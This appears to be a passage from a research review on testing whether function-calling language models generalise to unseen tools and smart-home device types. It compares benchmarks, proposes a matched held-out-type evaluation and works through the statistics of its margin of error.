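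*Toolcompass* shows that comparing familiar and unseen tools can be misleading. It counts a task as out-of-distribution if it needs at least one unseen tool, so the other tools in the task may be familiar. The figures below, all in per cent, are success rates on the AppWorld benchmark and a type of F1 score on the FTRL benchmark. The Qwen model was trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with the familiar tools, while GPT-5.5 was only prompted.

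| Benchmark | Model | Familiar tools | At least one unseen tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Qwen3.5-9B, trained | 70.8 | 61.2 |
| AppWorld | GPT-5.5, prompted | 70.2 | 63.1 |
| FTRL | Qwen3.5-9B, trained | 38.7 | 61.2 |
| FTRL | GPT-5.5, prompted | 33.1 | 54.3 |

On FTRL, the tasks with unseen tools are probably easier than those with familiar tools. The trained model scores much higher on them, but GPT-5.5, which did not receive this training, shows almost the same difference. There are also only 32 tasks with unseen tools, compared with 168 with familiar tools.

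On AppWorld, the trained model scores 9.7 points lower on tasks with unseen tools than on familiar tasks, and GPT-5.5 scores 7.2 points lower. If GPT-5.5's drop reflects how much harder the unseen tasks are, the trained model's lack of practice with the tools accounts for only about 2.5 points of its drop. With 168 familiar tasks and 417 unseen ones, a difference that small could easily be chance.

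## How the test sets differ and what each can show

A test of how well a model controls unseen device types should change the device type and little else, and do so for many types. None of the smart-home tests does both. Most also change the homes or the functions, or leave it unclear how many of the devices belong to a new type. The table shows these differences, with a dash where a detail is unknown or does not apply.

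| Test | Held out of training | New device types | Writer of the requests | What else changed | Score | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HomeBench, new devices | Beds and perhaps pet feeders | 2 at most | Probably GPT-3.5 | Possibly the homes | Exact match, F1 | Some transfer to one or two types, with explicit requests |
| Trek-Robust, new homes | 20 homes | At least 3 per home | GPT-5, from HomeBench requests | Rooms, layouts, similar devices in one room | Exact match | New homes as a whole are harder |
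| Trail, 80 training homes | 20 HomeBench homes | None | GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 | Nothing | Exact match | Trail can handle a new layout |
| LLMind 2.0 | 120 invented devices | Unknown | GPT-4 | Nothing | Exact match on arguments | A small model can fill in arguments for more devices from the same generator |
| Chain-of-Tools | 837 lookup functions | None | ChatGPT, from existing questions | – | Correct function ranked first | Descriptions lead a model to some new functions |
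| Hammer, random names | Function and argument names | None | Seal-Tools | Nothing | Correct answers | Some models depend on names |
| FunctionGemma | 15 phone functions | None | A larger language model | Wording | Exact match, in order | Training on one fixed list can hurt on another |
| String | Some apps | None | – | – | Tasks solved | Practice with a uniform format saves tokens |
| SimuHome and SMH-Bench | Nothing | None | – | – | Task success | General models find schedules and rules harder than simple commands |

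The claims are narrow because a score cannot show the separate effects of changes that occur together. For example, Trek-Robust's new homes have both new rooms and new device types.

### Three meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Li and colleagues call their test on beds and pet feeders "out-of-distribution" because they consider both devices previously unseen. In function-calling research, the term often means only that the test comes from a different benchmark. Scores reported by device category can also be mistaken for a test of new devices when every category was in the training data.

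In *GenesisFunc*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) define "out-of-domain" by benchmark. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on conversations they built around 1,000 functions from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public benchmark. They call BFCL "in-domain" and two other benchmarks, API-Bank and ACEBench, "out-of-domain". They then repeated the training with ACEBench's functions added. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

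| Training | BFCL | API-Bank | ACEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 83.20 | 55.56 | 70.79 |
| BFCL's functions | 88.55 | 64.79 | 78.64 |
| BFCL's and ACEBench's functions | 87.89 | 65.11 | 81.87 |

The ACEBench score rose by 7.9 points without ACEBench's functions in the training data and by another 3.2 points with them. About 70% of the total gain therefore came without training on those functions. Adding them hardly changed the API-Bank score, so the last 3.2 points probably came from familiarity with ACEBench's functions and not just from more training data.

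This comparison is more informative than the label "out-of-domain" because the test stays the same while the training data change. It may still overstate transfer, since some ACEBench functions could closely resemble those in BFCL.

Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, also use "out-of-distribution" for datasets a model was not trained on. They fine-tuned the same model separately on three datasets of equal size, including one they had made with more varied wording and argument values. They tested each version on the other datasets.

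On the ToolACE dataset, the version trained on the varied data scored 67.0%, and the version trained on a third dataset, APIGen, scored 63.2%. The version trained on the varied data did better on single calls (84.4% against 71.7%) but worse on requests that needed several calls at once (61.3% against 70.0%). A different benchmark can change the wording, the mix of requests and the functions together, so an overall score does not show which change caused a gain or a loss. By this definition, testing a model trained on HomeBench on another set of homes would be an out-of-distribution test even if both sets contained only lights.

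### Xiaomi's MiCU: scores by category, with every category familiar

In *MiCU*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a four-billion-parameter model that interprets commands in Xiaomi's smart-home app. They tested it on about 9,000 labelled requests from the app's logs and reported separate scores for the most common device categories. These scores do not measure transfer to new device types. The training data cover 28 categories, including simple examples that a program generated from every category's specifications, and the paper does not describe leaving any category out of training.

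The scores still show how much accuracy varies between device types. The figures below are percentages of requests for which a model predicted the right action and value.

| Model | Lights | Air conditioners | Switches | Sockets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 50.79 | 67.84 | 41.32 | 62.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted | 48.76 | 65.88 | 30.74 | 37.27 |
| MiCU | 87.03 | 92.01 | 83.24 | 80.49 |

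DeepSeek-V3.2 scored more than twice as high on air conditioners as on switches, although both are ordinary household devices. A model could therefore score low on a new device type because the type is difficult, rather than because it was absent from training. Han and colleagues note that lights are difficult partly because a home often has several similar ones.

MiCU's training also shows why a test of new devices should keep the wording constant. Having a device type in the training data helped little when real users phrased their requests differently from the training examples. The generated examples covered every valid action in every category but used fixed templates. A model trained only on these examples predicted 20.79% of actions correctly on real requests, compared with 24.21% for the original model with prompting alone. A model trained only on 20,000 of the harder requests from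 Xiaomi's logs reached 88.61%.

A faster version, MiCU-fast, replaces the description of each device category with one special token, whose meaning it learns during training. This shortens prompts by 31.9% on average, but developers would have to train a new token for each new category, such as pet feeders, as they would for each new function in ToolkenGPT.

A model can also score highly on a test that contains no new commands. In *SCENIC*, Hu, Lang and Mai (2026) tested very small models on 200 smart-home requests, and the best one got 99.0% exactly right. All 200 correct commands also occur in the training data. They state that the test measures generalisation to new wording within a fixed set of actions. One of their models can only choose among the 1,411 commands in the training data, so it could not control a new device, however well it scored.

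*SmartIntent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) held out languages instead. It fine-tuned models on 1,000 Chinese examples and tested them on 2,000 in Chinese, English and French.

### A stronger test, step by step

Leaving one HomeBench device type out of training at a time would be a good start. To isolate the effect of the new type, researchers would also have to compare each request about it with a similar request about a familiar device.

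1. Sort the devices by type, and group types that have nearly the same functions. Humidifiers and dehumidifiers would form one group.
2. Remove one group from the training data and fine-tune the model on the rest. Then restore that group, remove the next one and start again from the same pretrained model.
3. Test each model in the homes and with the sentence patterns used in training.
4. Match every request about the new type with one about a familiar type, in the same room and with the same number of commands and the same kind of value.
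5. Add an impossible version of every request.
6. For each group, subtract the score on familiar devices from the score on new ones, separately for valid and impossible requests. Then average the differences over the groups.

If aromatherapy devices were the held-out type, one set of matched requests might look like this:

| Version | New type | Familiar type |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Set the intensity of the aromatherapy device in the study to 60" | "Set the brightness of the light in the study to 60" |
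| Valid: the study has both devices | `study.aromatherapy.set_intensity(60)` | `study.light.set_brightness(60)` |
| Impossible: the study has neither | `error_input` | `error_input` |

In the second step, researchers would have to delete the requests that operate an aromatherapy device and also remove that device type from the training registries, the impossible requests, and longer requests that combine it with other devices. If they deleted only the requests that operate it, the model could learn from the registries that the device is never the right choice, and from the impossible requests to refuse whenever a user mentions it.

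Parts of this method already exist. Masood and colleagues told GPT-5 to make exactly one meaningful change to a home for each test item and leave every other value unchanged. The same rule would keep the two homes in a pair comparable. In SmartIntent, a program chooses the device, action and value, which sets the correct answer, and a language model writes only the wording. This would prevent the errors an LLM can introduce when it writes the answer key.

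The pairs should also vary in how much is new to the model. The request above needs a new device name but a familiar function, because humidifiers also have `set_intensity`. A request to change how often the aromatherapy device sprays would also need a new function, if no other device has one like it. Separate results for the two kinds of request would show whether the new device or the new function causes more trouble.

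Matching two devices does not make them equally difficult to control. Training a second model on every device type would help correct for this. If that model scores 4 points lower on aromatherapy devices than on their familiar matches, and the model that never trained on aromatherapy devices scores 14 points lower, then the missing training accounts for about 10 of the 14 points.

### Why the number of types limits the conclusion

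Suppose researchers hold out five types in turn and test 200 valid pairs for each. The scores in this example are invented.

| Held-out type | Familiar devices | New device | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air purifier | 92% | 90% | −2 |
| Curtain | 94% | 86% | −8 |
| Water heater | 91% | 81% | −10 |
| Media player | 90% | 72% | −18 |
| Bin | 93% | 61% | −32 |
| Average | 92% | 78% | −14 |

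The test has 1,000 pairs. Suppose only the familiar request succeeds in 20% of them and only the new one in 6%, which gives the 14-point difference. If the pairs were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about ±3 points.

However, that margin applies only to these five types. For a conclusion about device types in general, each type counts as one observation.

The five differences have a standard deviation of 11.6 points, so their average has a standard error of 11.6/√5, or 5.2 points. With only five observations, the multiplier for a 95% margin is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96. The margin is therefore ±14.4 points, and the true average could be anywhere from a fall of 28 points to no fall.

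The margin depends on the number of types, T, and the number of pairs per type, n:

margin = t × √((τ² + σ²/n) / T)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true differences between types, σ is the standard deviation for single pairs, and t is the multiplier, which shrinks as T grows. In the example, τ is about 11 points and σ about 49. Raising n reduces only the second term, while raising T reduces both.

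| Types | Pairs per type | Total pairs | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 400 | ±104 points |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | ±14.4 points |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | ±13.8 points |
| 15 | 67 | 1,005 | ±7.0 points |
| 15 | 200 | 3,000 | ±6.4 points |

Using ten times as many requests about the same five device types barely improves the estimate, but spreading the original 1,000 pairs over 15 types halves the margin of error. With two types, as in HomeBench's test, the margin is wider than the whole scale, so the result provides almost no information about device types in general.

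The spread in this example is invented but not extreme. Across the four categories in the MiCU table, the standard deviation of the scores is about 12 points for GPT-4o, 15 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 5 for MiCU. Those scores are for ordinary devices, though, and matching would remove some of the differences between them.

Even testing 15 types would not answer the question for every household device. HomeBench uses selected common types rather than a random sample, and Xiaomi alone lists more than 113 device subcategories. The models in such a test would also share most of their training data, so their results would not be fully independent. Researchers should therefore publish the difference for each type as well as the average. In the example, the average fall is 14 points, but the model runs the air purifier almost perfectly and fails with the bin about four times in ten.

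### Functions generated for the test

Holding out a type from fine-tuning does not remove it from pretraining. Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, avoid this problem with FuncBenchGen, a program that creates new functions each time it runs a test. Here is one of them in a simplified layout:

```
func_yep(mfmjsy: integer)
   input:   type_uxe, subtype_muw
   output:  type_beo, subtype_dej
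```

The model receives a starting value, such as `mfmjsy = 731`, and has to find the value of another variable. It calls `func_yep(731)`, looks for a function that accepts the type of the result, and continues until it reaches the target. The program sets how many calls the task needs and how many irrelevant functions are on the list. The program also generates the names and values just before the test, so a model cannot have memorised the answers.

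The seven models could copy meaningless function names from a list but often failed when a task required a long chain of calls. GPT-5 solved 72.5% of tasks that required five functions and 15.0% of those that required 20. The most common mistake, at 67% to 81% of each model's errors, was to use a value that the model had not yet obtained. Calls to non-existent functions made up 2.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, and the other six models made no such calls.

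FuncBenchGen is much less realistic in exchange. Its types have no meaning, every value is a three-digit whole number, and each function returns a single value. There is no conditional logic, such as "if the window is open, turn off the heating". A wrong input produces a random wrong number instead of an error message, whereas models tested on SimuHome often used error messages to correct themselves.

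Maekawa and colleagues argue that the tasks keep the main difficulty of many real-world tasks. For example, to book a taxi after a sightseeing tour near a hotel, a model must find the hotel's location, then the available tours, then the time and place for the taxi. Each step depends on an earlier result, and the model has to work out the order from the functions' descriptions.

The argument is reasonable for long chains of calls, but most home commands need only one call per device. Their difficulty lies more in matching a request to a function's purpose, and FuncBenchGen's functions have none. For example, a model could not work out from `func_yep` whether to call it when a user says the cat is hungry. FuncBenchGen also protects only against memorisation of particular functions. Its code is public, so a developer could train a model on thousands of similar tasks.

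A home test could use generated names but keep meaningful descriptions. A pet feeder might become `kitchen.vorn.func_yep(int)`, described as "releases one to five portions of dry food". The model would still need to understand what the cat needs, as it would in a real home, but it could not have seen the names of the device or its function in pretraining. For both devices in each pair, researchers could run the matched requests once with ordinary names and once with generated ones. If the performance gap between new and familiar devices grew with the generated names, the ordinary names had probably been helping the model with the new device.
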